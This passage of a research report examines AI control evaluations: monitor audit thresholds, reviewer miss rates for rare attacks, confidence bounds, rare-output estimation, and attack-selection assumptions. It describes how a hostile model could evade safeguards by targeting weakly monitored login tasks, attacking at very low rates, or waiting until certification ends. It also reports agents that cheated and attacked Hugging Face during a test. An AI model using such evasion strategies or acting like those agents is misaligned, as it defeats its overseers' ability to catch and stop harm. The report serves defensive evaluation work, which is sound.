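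If they left system administration out, they would make the opposite error. The monitor would flag 4,900 of the other tasks and, because the threshold would be lower, at least 2,000 system administration tasks as well. The total of at least 6,900 audits is 38% more than the reviewers can handle, so the developer could not achieve the test's catch rate in practice. The sample of honest work also has to be large, because only two of 400 honest transcripts would lie above a 0.5% threshold, compared with 100 of 20,000. The developer can usually take these transcripts from work the model has already done.

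Review queues cause a similar problem. If the deployment's million tasks take 100 days, the reviewers audit about 50 a day. The evaluation produced 144 catches, so at least 144 attacks would need review. If the evaluators sent them all to the reviewers on one day, along with the usual audits, the workload would almost quadruple. Some reviews would come too late to prevent the harm, and the evaluators would count some attacks as successful even though the reviewers would normally have stopped them. If the evaluators brought in extra staff to clear the queue, they might instead measure a faster response than the company could sustain.

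A monitor that remembers earlier alerts might become stricter after several suspicious transcripts in a row. Such runs would occur constantly in a test made up of attacks but almost never in deployment. The evaluators can give the monitor a typical history of honest work before each attack, so that it starts in the same state as it would before a real attack.

### Reviewers who rarely see an attack

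People may also review differently when attacks are common, and in an evaluation half of the transcripts might be attacks. In the example, real attacks are much rarer among the transcripts people review. Reviewers catch 45 of every 100 attacks, and the monitor must flag slightly more than that because reviewers will dismiss a few real attacks as harmless. If it flags about 50, only about 1% of the 5,000 audits are of real attacks, and a team of reviewers would typically work through about 100 false alarms before seeing the first real attack.

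Psychologists have compared almost exactly these two conditions in studies of visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered, semi-transparent images, a simplified version of baggage screening. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, observers went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

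The closest parallel to a control evaluation is a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a breast-screening service's normal work. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of patients with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each case. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

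The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, as Wolfe told WBUR (2011), so the 30% isn't a fair measure of the hospital's normal performance. The difference between the two rates is more informative, but rarity may not explain all of it, because the settings also differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation was the cause, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

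Detection seems to get worse as targets become rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players screen luggage, and found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

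*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects showed no reliable change. This suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. Their reluctance increased more when they learned after each search whether they had been right. A reviewer who soon learns that each alert was a false alarm would get similar feedback.

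The true effect may be smaller than this average suggests, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished. Some experiments also found no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, for example, found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. All these studies concern images, and someone who spends an hour or two reading an AI model's transcript has more time to think and may be affected less.

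Even so, an effect as large as the one found in the hospital would matter. Suppose the monitor flags 51.1% of attacks and reviewers in the evaluation miss 12% of those, which gives the measured catch rate of 45%. If reviewers missed 30% in deployment, the catch rate would fall to 35.8%. The risk would rise from 10% to 12.3% if all the newly missed attacks failed silently, and to 18.4% if one in three of them did the harm.

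The evaluators can reduce this error by measuring separately how often the monitor flags attacks and how often reviewers catch the flagged ones. They can test the monitor on hundreds of attacks at once, since a fixed monitor without memory scores each transcript the same way however common attacks are. They can then mix some of the flagged attacks into the reviewers' ordinary queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Reviewing 144 flagged attacks would take almost five months at one a day. Adding five a day would shorten this to about a month, but attacks would then make up about 9% of audits instead of 1%.

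Inserting attacks can make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants searched for a target letter that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets to 250 ordinary ones, and gave feedback on the added displays, participants found more of the targets in the ordinary ones. The researchers' later experiments suggest that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport screeners who met a run of bags with many banned objects remained better at finding them after the objects became rare again. Evaluators who want to measure normal alertness should therefore test reviewers before exposing them to many attacks.

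Many countries require airports to insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. An AI developer could similarly insert test attacks throughout the deployment, at the same rate as in the evaluation, so that reviewers would expect attacks about equally often in both. This would make the measurement more realistic even if it didn't improve detection. The evidence on whether it would improve detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and his co-workers tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

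The mix of inserted attacks matters too. People looking for two kinds of target at once miss the rarer kind more often, according to *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, extra targets mainly helped people find real targets of the same kind. Reviewers who saw equal numbers of firewall and login attacks in an evaluation might therefore recognise login attacks more readily than in a deployment where firewall attacks were three times as common. To avoid this, the evaluators could test the monitor on 200 attacks of each type but insert flagged attacks into the reviewers' queue in the proportions expected in deployment. If the monitor flagged the same share of each type, three-quarters of the inserted attacks should be firewall attacks. In the example, however, the safeguards caught 54% of firewall attacks and only 18% of login attacks. If reviewers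 dismissed the same share of flagged attacks of each type, flagged firewall attacks would outnumber flagged login attacks by nine to one in deployment, so nine in ten of the inserted attacks should be firewall attacks.

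## How uncertain the estimate is, and what to do when no attack gets through

The 10% risk in the worked example comes from 400 attacks, of which 32 succeeded undetected. Another 400 attacks under the same attack policy would give a slightly different figure. Evaluators can calculate how much the estimate is likely to vary between batches, but the usual formulas are unreliable if a few runs have most of the weight or if no attack succeeds.

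### The interval around 10%

Unequal weights tend to make an estimate less precise, because the heavily weighted runs have more influence on it. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 200 firewall attacks (type A) have a weight of 1.5 each, and the 200 login attacks (type B) have a weight of 0.5 each. The weights add up to 400 and their squares to 500, so the effective sample size is 160,000/500 = 320. By this measure, the unequal weights reduce precision as much as losing 80 of the 400 runs would.

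The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, takes more work because the risk is a ratio of measured rates. The delta method approximates the ratio by a straight line near the measured values. If s is wrong by a small amount Δs and c by Δc, the risk is wrong by about:

(cΔs − sΔc)/(s + c)² = 1.8Δs − 0.2Δc

The evaluators therefore give each undetected success a value of 1.8, each catch a value of −0.2 and each silent failure a value of 0. These values have a variance of 0.0812 among the type A runs and 0.4141 among the type B runs. To get the variance of the risk, the evaluators multiply each of these by the square of the type's share of attacks in deployment and divide by its number of runs:

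0.75² × 0.0812/200 + 0.25² × 0.4141/200 = 0.000358

The square root is 0.0189, so the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%.

The straight line is an approximation. If the evaluators do the same calculation on the logarithm of s/c and convert back, the interval moves up slightly, from 6.3–13.7% to 6.9–14.4%. The difference matters more when fewer attacks succeed. Here, almost two-thirds of the variance comes from type A, mainly because only four of those attacks succeeded, and a count of two or six would be unsurprising if the expected number were four. Each type A success also has three times the weight of a type B success.

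The effective sample size understates how precise this test is. Treating the test as 320 ordinary runs would give a standard error of 2.4 points, but the actual standard error is 1.9. Running 300 attacks of type A and 100 of type B would have made all the weights equal, but the standard error would have been slightly higher, at 2.0 points. The formula for the effective sample size uses only the weights, so it doesn't account for the benefit of testing more of the attacks that are likely to succeed. It is more useful for detecting badly unequal weights than as a substitute for the standard error.

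The interval covers only random sampling error. It doesn't include, for example, the error from choosing the worst of several attack policies based on their measured results.

### When a few runs dominate

Suppose firewall tasks were so hard to reproduce that the evaluators ran only 10 of them, along with 390 login tasks. Each firewall run would have a weight of 30 and each login run a weight of about 0.26, and the effective sample size would be 18.

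Only 2% of firewall attacks succeed, so there is an 82% chance that none of the 10 would succeed. If none did, and catches occurred at their usual rate, the evaluators would report a risk of about 7%. One success would raise that to about 20%. The weighted estimate of s would still be right on average over many evaluations, but about four in five of them would report too low a risk.

The calculated standard error would be too small to reveal the problem. With no successes among the firewall runs, the delta method treats the success rate for firewall attacks as exactly zero and gives a standard error of 2.0 points, when the true figure is 6.8 points. Evaluators should therefore check the largest weights and the effective sample size as well as the interval. The weights and effective sample size depend only on the test plan, so evaluators should ideally check them before running anything.

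Running the same task repeatedly also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. If the 200 login attacks were eight runs each of 25 tasks, the 28 successes might all come from four tasks, with the simulated model succeeding in seven of the eight runs of each. The evaluators would then have found four weak tasks, which is much less evidence about future login tasks than finding 28.

The loss depends on ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If the evaluators run each task m times, they should divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective sample size. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.1, so the 200 runs are about as informative as 65 runs of different tasks. The standard error of the risk estimate rises to 2.5 points and the interval widens to 5–15%. More repeats would help little, because even unlimited runs of the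 same 25 tasks would be only as informative as 25/0.3, or about 83, runs of different tasks.

Evaluators who don't know ρ can use a bootstrap. They draw tasks at random from their data, with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together, and recalculate the risk. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the repeated runs.

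### Zero successes in 400 attacks

Suppose the monitor is much better and none of the 400 attacks succeeds undetected, while the catch rate is still 45%. The estimated risk and its delta-method standard error are then both zero. Neither figure is believable, because even if the true success rate s were 0.5%, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no successes in 400 attacks.

The evaluators can instead report the largest s that is reasonably compatible with the result. By convention, this is the value at which 400 attacks in a row without a success would happen 5% of the time:

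(1 − s)^400 = 0.05

The 95% upper bound on s is 0.75%. When no attack gets through, dividing 3 by the number of attacks approximates this bound well. With c = 0.45, the bound on the risk over a long deployment is 0.0075/0.4575, or about 1.6%.

| Attacks without an undetected success | Upper bound on s | Upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.66% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.33% |
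| 6,660 | 0.045% | 0.10% |

A developer who wanted to bound the risk at 0.1% would need about 6,660 attacks with no undetected successes, almost 17 times as many as in the original test. One undetected success would raise the requirement to about 10,500 attacks.

The same bound can be calculated from decisive attacks alone, meaning those that either succeed or are caught. The risk is the share of these attacks that succeed, so bounding it at 0.1% takes about 3,000 catches and no successes, however many other attacks fail silently. A red team whose attacks mostly fail silently will therefore need many more runs to reach that bound.

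The table also assumes that the test has the same mix of attacks as the deployment. With 200 attacks of each type, the evaluators must allow for the possibility that only type A attacks can succeed, and type A makes up three-quarters of the deployment's attacks but only half of the test. The bound on s rises by a factor of 1.5, the largest weight, to 1.1%, and the bound on the risk rises to 2.4%. Testing more login attacks narrowed the interval slightly when some attacks succeeded, but it raises the bound when none do. Evaluators who expect no successes should keep the weights close to equal.

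Running thousands more attacks is expensive when each one takes hours of work in a simulated company network. A stronger red team may produce some successful attacks, as Griffin and colleagues found, but the estimate then describes a different set of attacks. Researchers who study rare outputs of language models have worked on the related problem of estimating the probability of an event that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

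### Rare inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined this problem for language models in the Alignment Research Center's experiment with rare tokens. Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness was in the input.

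To get true values for comparison, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each kind of text. Importance sampling was the most accurate method tested, but it still often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them.

Their main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, works without finding such an input. It splits the model's final internal state into two parts and combines each first part with every second part, including those from other inputs. This turns 65,536 real states, one for each permitted run of the model, into more than four billion synthetic ones. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

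Wu and Hilton were interested in this alternative because searching for inputs can fail completely. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it is convinced that the year is 2032. Testers would struggle to write newspaper articles consistent enough to convince it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a different method, adaptive multilevel splitting, to the same small models and tokens. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states and scores each by how close the chosen token is to being the model's top choice. It then replaces the lowest-scoring states with copies of the survivors and makes small random changes to the copies. Repeating this moves the population towards the rare event, and multiplying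 the survival rates from each round gives the estimated probability. If half the states survived each of 20 rounds, the estimate would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million.

The method seldom gives an estimate of zero, but it samples internal states from a fitted statistical distribution, and some of these may not correspond to any possible text. The distribution fitted poorly for some kinds of input, which led to severe underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer who fears missing a catastrophe, although a method that overestimates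 in one setting may not do so in another.

Even the true values in this experiment were uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative standard error of 48%. The type A success rate in the worked example has a similar relative error because it is also estimated from four events.

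### Rare responses to a single prompt

Language models usually pick each token at random from a range of likely ones, so a prompt that usually gets a safe response can occasionally get a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a harmful response to individual prompts. They showed that checking only one response per prompt can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

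Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing responses from a version of the model whose internal activity they have altered so that it refuses less often. They use another model to classify which responses are harmful. Each response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses, but these are less like the original model's, so the weights become more unequal. To balance the two effects, Angell and colleagues can blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original model partway through a response. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

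Across five models, the estimates from 1,000 responses per prompt generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The evidence is weaker for rarer events. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only once, on average, in the 10,000 responses used for checking, and the main comparison left out prompts where none of those responses were harmful. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is far too low for this check to confirm.

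The probability also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% when the researchers used the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. A very precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to similar prompts, for the same reason that repeated attacks on one task provide less evidence than attacks on different tasks.

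Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the same kind of probability without altering the model. They generate many responses in parallel and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to show the behaviour, then give every group about the same number of continuations. If a promising group contains one unfinished response with a weight of 1/100, they might make five copies with a weight of 1/500 each and continue them separately. In crowded groups, they drop some responses and add their weight to those that remain. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour. It is right on average however the researchers form the groups, but poor groups make it vary widely between runs.

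The main test used a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activity early in the story and by toxicity later, and it was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.16 times as many responses. Another version matched ordinary sampling. A third was worse because it grouped unfinished stories by how toxic they already were. Random grouping was worse still, as precise as ordinary sampling with 0.18 times as many responses.

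Even the best version was unreliable in a single run. Over 40 runs of 14,336 responses each, its estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2.00 in 100,000. When Liu and colleagues tested the method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt, its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000. By the formula behind the figure of 2.16, that makes the method only about 0.6 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The tenfold savings in the earlier paper may therefore not hold for a different model and kind of event.

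On requests for harmful information, the new method had smaller average errors than competing methods for the three categories of harm that Liu and colleagues report in most detail. But the harmful responses behind each estimate had an effective sample size of only about 1 to 6, and the events had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they were not very rare.

Weighted ensemble sampling can also remain accurate if the definition of harm changes after sampling. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after generating the stories, making the event about seven times as common, the best versions of their method had errors of about 1% to 2%. The methods that concentrated on the original event had errors of around 60%, because they rarely generated the milder stories that now counted.

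### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast from the ten test prompts with the largest p, the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find a p that large. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that the points will lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to larger numbers of prompts.

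The line can be used to forecast three quantities: the largest p likely to occur in a deployment, the share of prompts with a p above some threshold, and the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one response in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. Aggregate risk resembles catastrophe risk, except that it assumes the deployment never ends early because an attack was caught.

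In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts of the largest p were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the values. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the simpler method's were too low 72% of the time. An error of a factor of 50 may be tolerable for a probability of one in a trillion, but it would make a risk estimate near 1% almost useless. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment, so they are of little use for predicting the risk from an attacker who chooses unusual prompts.

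### From harmful text to an attack that a monitor misses

None of these studies estimates the probability that an attack succeeds and a monitor misses it. Going by Liu and colleagues' descriptions, the other methods for rare outputs that they survey don't either. The rare events in this work are single tokens, toxic stories, harmful answers or bad choices in a multiple-choice question, and no monitor checks for them.

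| Study | Probability estimated | Main obstacle in a control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A random input makes a chosen token the top choice | An attack takes many tokens and actions |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same, by way of internal states | A monitor cannot read a state that has no text |
| Angell and colleagues | A response to one prompt is harmful | Weights become very unequal over long runs |
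| Liu and colleagues | A response to one prompt scores above a threshold | The test must copy half-finished work on live systems |
| Jones and colleagues | The behaviour appears somewhere among many prompts | Each attack needs its own success probability |

Changing the definition of the event is the easiest step. Wu and Hilton point out that the event can be anything a fixed procedure can check, including another model's classification of the output. For a control evaluation, the procedure would run the attack in the proxy environment and check whether the harm occurred and whether the monitor's score stayed below the audit threshold. The evaluators would still need ordinary attack runs to measure c, because a sampler weighted towards undetected successes would produce few catches.

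Evaluators using this method would also have to choose the right model as the target. Applying it to the untrusted model behaving normally would mix the chance that the model attacks with the chance that the attack succeeds. To estimate s, they must start from the simulated attacker and estimate how often its attacks succeed undetected. They must be able to sample from this attacker repeatedly. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each transcript, which is hard to calculate if the red team has rewritten the transcript many times using feedback.

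Long transcripts are a more serious problem. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the weights of the individual turns, but they haven't tested it. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a response of 500 tokens, the effective sample size would be about 29% of the number of runs. For an agent's transcript of 5,000 tokens, it would be about four millionths of the number of runs, so a single run would usually dominate the estimate. Evaluators might reduce the problem by altering the model only during the few steps that matter most.

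Such a sampler also gives no simple bound if it finds no successful attacks. In the example with no successes, the bound on s was proportional to the largest weight, which was only 1.5. Over thousands of tokens, the largest possible weight is enormous, so zero successes from an altered model would not rule out a substantial s.

Weighted ensemble sampling suits long tasks better because it needs no ratios between two models. But copying an unfinished attack means copying the servers, files and running programs as well as the text. The copies would also share everything that happened before the split, so their results would be correlated, like those of repeated runs of one task. Still, the evaluators could use the same runs to estimate s at several audit budgets, just as Liu and colleagues reused their stories for milder definitions of toxicity. They could also test the method at a very small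 audit budget, where the monitor misses enough attacks to check the estimate with an ordinary count.

Extrapolation would need more information about each attack than whether it succeeded. Evaluators could run each attack many times to estimate its success probability, but if nothing succeeds, they have no large values to extrapolate from. They could use the monitor's scores instead, since an attack that scores just above the threshold is closer to escaping notice than one that scores far above it. It is an open question whether the lowest scores follow a straight line as reliably as the probabilities of Jones and colleagues.

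Control evaluators can already use a simple form of splitting. An undetected success requires the attacker to complete the side task and the monitor to miss the attack, so s is the completion rate multiplied by the miss rate among completed attacks. If the simulated model completes its side task in a quarter of its attempts, 400 ordinary attacks would test the monitor on only about 100 completed ones. If the red team instead supplied 400 completed attacks and the monitor missed none, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.75%. Multiplying by the completion rate would lower the bound on s to 0.19%, and the bound on the risk from 1.6% to about 0.4%, before allowing for uncertainty in the completion rate. The lower figure holds only if attacks completed with the red team's help are at least as hard to detect as those the model completes alone.

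## Assumptions about which tasks the model attacks, how often and when

The 6–14% interval around the 10% estimate accounts for random variation in the 400 runs. It is valid only if the model would make three-quarters of its attacks on firewall tasks (type A) and one-quarter on login tasks (type B), as the red team's attack policy assumes. A different split could change the estimate far more than another 400 runs would.

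### One set of runs, many possible risks

The evaluators can keep the results of all 400 runs and change only the weights. If 80% of attacks happened on login tasks, for example, the weight would fall from 1.5 to 0.4 for firewall runs and rise from 0.5 to 1.6 for login runs.

| Share of attacks on login tasks | s | c | Risk over a long deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.540 | 3.6% |
| 25% | 0.050 | 0.450 | 10.0% |
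| 50% | 0.080 | 0.360 | 18.2% |
| 80% | 0.116 | 0.252 | 31.5% |
| 100% | 0.140 | 0.180 | 43.8% |

No split can take the risk outside this range, because the combined risk is always a weighted average of the two types' risks.

A model that attacks less often can be more selective about which tasks it attacks. The million tasks include only 25 login tasks, so a model that attacks 100 times has to attack the 75 firewall tasks as well. A model that attacks 25 times can attack only login tasks, which creates a risk of 43.8%. Even a model that attacks three login tasks and then stops creates a risk of 30%, three times that of the model that attacks 100 times. The attack rate drops out of the formula for a long deployment only if the mix of attacked tasks stays the same, and a model that attacks less often can choose a more dangerous mix.

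The success rate for each of the two types is itself an average over easier and harder tasks. In the earlier case where all 28 login successes came from four tasks, a model that attacked only those four would have an 87.5% chance of causing the harm on its first attempt.

### What a model would need to know

To choose login tasks deliberately, the model would need to know that the safeguards catch login attacks less often (18%) than firewall attacks (54%). It would also need to know whether it could complete the side task. Learning this by attempting attacks would be dangerous, because the safeguards catch 45% of attacks at the 75/25 mix. The model would also need some idea of which tasks lie ahead to decide whether to use a mediocre opportunity or wait for a better one.

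Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, estimated how much a model would gain from knowing its own abilities. In their scenario, a hostile model comes across a series of possible weaknesses in the safeguards and could exploit a fraction f of them. It attacks when its confidence is above a threshold, and the monitors catch a fraction p_C of its failed attempts. The probability that it succeeds before they catch it is:

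1/(1 + (1 − f)/f × FPR/TPR × p_C)

TPR is the share of exploitable weaknesses that the model attacks, and FPR is the share of other weaknesses that it attacks. If the model chooses its targets at random, the two are equal and the formula reduces to s/(s + c), with s = f and c = (1 − f) × p_C. If it chooses better than at random, the ratio of successes to catches rises by a factor of TPR/FPR.

To measure these rates, the researchers asked language models how likely they were to solve various Python programming tasks, and then had them try. They set f and p_C so that random choice would give a 5% chance of escape. For many models, the measured judgement roughly doubled that chance, which implies a TPR/FPR of about 2.1. The same factor would raise the 10% risk in the worked example to 19%. Attacking only login tasks corresponds to a factor of 7, which would require much better judgement than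 most of these models showed.

This evidence is weak, however, because the test involved solving programming problems rather than hiding sabotage, and it had no monitor. The estimates also have wide error bars because they rest on the few tasks for which a model gave its highest confidence.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) extended the work to longer tasks. All the models overestimated how likely they were to succeed, although most did better than random guessing at telling which tasks they could do. On software tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they went along. In another experiment, models could accept or decline each of a series of jobs, earning a dollar for a success and losing a dollar for a failure. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned from failed jobs to accept fewer, which raised their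 profits even though they became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and the Claude models got better at predicting their own success as they became more capable. To assume that its model would choose its attacks badly, a developer would have to test that model in a setup that includes the monitors.

### Misbehaviour without a strategy

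A model may also cause harm without trying to get past the safeguards. Suppose it is equally likely to go wrong on any task that involves firewall or login settings. Three-quarters of these tasks involve firewalls, so three-quarters of the incidents will too. The 75/25 weights are then correct, and the evaluators can take them from the company's records without guessing the model's strategy. If the model instead looked for weaknesses and found that login attacks work best, the same weights would understate the risk by more than 30 points.

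Misbehaviour without such a strategy may also be spread unevenly over the tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which the test included by mistake. It also reports that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring worked. These agents acted deliberately, but which of them misbehaved depended largely on which tasks were impossible.

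Such a trigger would change the weights. Suppose 10% of firewall tasks and 40% of login tasks are impossible, and the model misbehaves only on those. The deployment would contain about 7.5 impossible firewall tasks and 10 impossible login tasks. With the same success and catch rates as before, the risk would be 20.9%.

Evaluators have a better chance of measuring the weights in such cases, because a model that isn't trying to appear safe should misbehave about as often in tests as in deployment on the same kinds of task. They can then use past incidents to learn what triggers the misbehaviour, and the methods for forecasting rare outputs become more useful. But they would need separate attack runs as well as separate weights, because such a model will probably be easier to catch. If they combined both kinds of misbehaviour in one figure, they would have to say what share of incidents they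 expected from each.

### Why evaluators assume the attack rate

A hostile model could attack so rarely that a test would probably contain no attacks, yet often enough to attack several times in deployment. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) examines whether current models could keep to such a rate. In its experiments, models were repeatedly asked to take a harmless but recognisable action, such as using an unusual word in a business email, at a given rate. Under the most favourable conditions, the GPT-5 models kept close to rates as low as one in 100,000.

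If a model takes an action once in every 100,000 trials on average, it takes about 460,000 independent trials to have a 99% chance of seeing the action at least once. For the example deployment, finding no attacks in a test of that size would give almost no reassurance, because a model that attacked at that rate would still bring a risk of 9.9%. For the risk to be 1%, the attack rate would have to be about one in 4.7 million. Confirming that with 99% confidence would take about 22 million tasks without an attack, or 22 times the whole deployment. The evaluators would also have to recognise every attack in the test and assume that the model attacks equally often when it isn't being tested.

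In the same experiments, no model could keep to the right rate without help when it had to work out that rate for itself. Successful attempts also depended on written reasoning, which a monitor could read. But larger and newer models did better, so a developer cannot count on these limits lasting. The experiments measured only whether models can follow an instruction to act rarely, and they are no evidence that any model would choose to.

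Evaluators therefore assume an attack rate. If the mix of tasks the model attacks is fixed, a high rate is the cautious choice. If the model can choose which tasks to attack, evaluators should also try lower rates and, for each one, assume that the model attacks the most vulnerable tasks.

### Waiting for the certificate

The model's attack rate may also change during the deployment. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until the test is over. The theorem assumes that an evaluator observes a system and then issues a certificate, that nobody can revoke the certificate or inspect the system afterwards, and that the adversary can see when the certificate is issued. Until then, the adversary leaves everything the evaluator can observe exactly as it would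 be in an unattacked system, and afterwards it attacks.

The proof is that the evaluator's data have the same probability distribution before the certificate whether or not the adversary is present, so the test certifies a system with the adversary as often as one without it. This holds even if the test adapts to earlier results or makes random choices.

Suppose the certificate allows H trials without inspection. Let v be the probability of a harmful event in each trial when the adversary is active, and p_clean the probability when it is not. If the test certifies an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least:

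H(v − p_clean)(1 − γ)

With 1,000 uninspected trials, v = 0.5, p_clean = 0 and a 95% chance of certification, the adversary causes at least 475 extra events on average. The length of the test does not appear in the formula. A stricter test lowers the bound only if it certifies fewer of the systems that nobody is attacking.

The adversary in Singh's experiments is an outsider who interferes with an AI system, but the argument applies equally to a model that waits for its own chance to attack. The main experiment used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with simulated tools. Singh took 48 systems that had passed the test and continued each one twice through the same four tasks, once with the adversary active and once without. There were 96 security violations in the 192 tasks with the adversary active, and none in the 192 without it, although one of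 those timed out. Counting the timeout as a violation, to be conservative, gives 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

Keeping the certificate secret may offer only limited protection. In another experiment, a language model played the adversary and received only unreliable hints about whether the test was still running. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that the test had ended while it was still running, and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks after certification, compared with 1.41 when the hints were meaningless. This result is less certain than the first because the difference was no longer statistically clear under the most unfavourable assumption about missing outcomes.

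A control evaluation avoids part of the problem because the red team supplies the attacks, so the evaluation doesn't rely on good behaviour as evidence of safety. The estimate also assumes that the monitor keeps running. The theorem becomes relevant if the developer relaxes precautions because the model has a clean record. Suppose the model behaves well for the first half of the deployment, the developer switches off the monitor, and the model makes 50 attacks in the second half. The risk is at least 1 − 0.95^50 = 92.3%, and probably higher, because some attacks that the monitor would have stopped will succeed.

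Singh also tested continued monitoring, with permanent shutdown after an alarm. Over 24 tasks, the average number of violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score. Roughly calculated, early stopping accounts for almost three-quarters of this reduction. The monitor shut down 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks completed fell from 24 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 deployments where the adversary was inactive.

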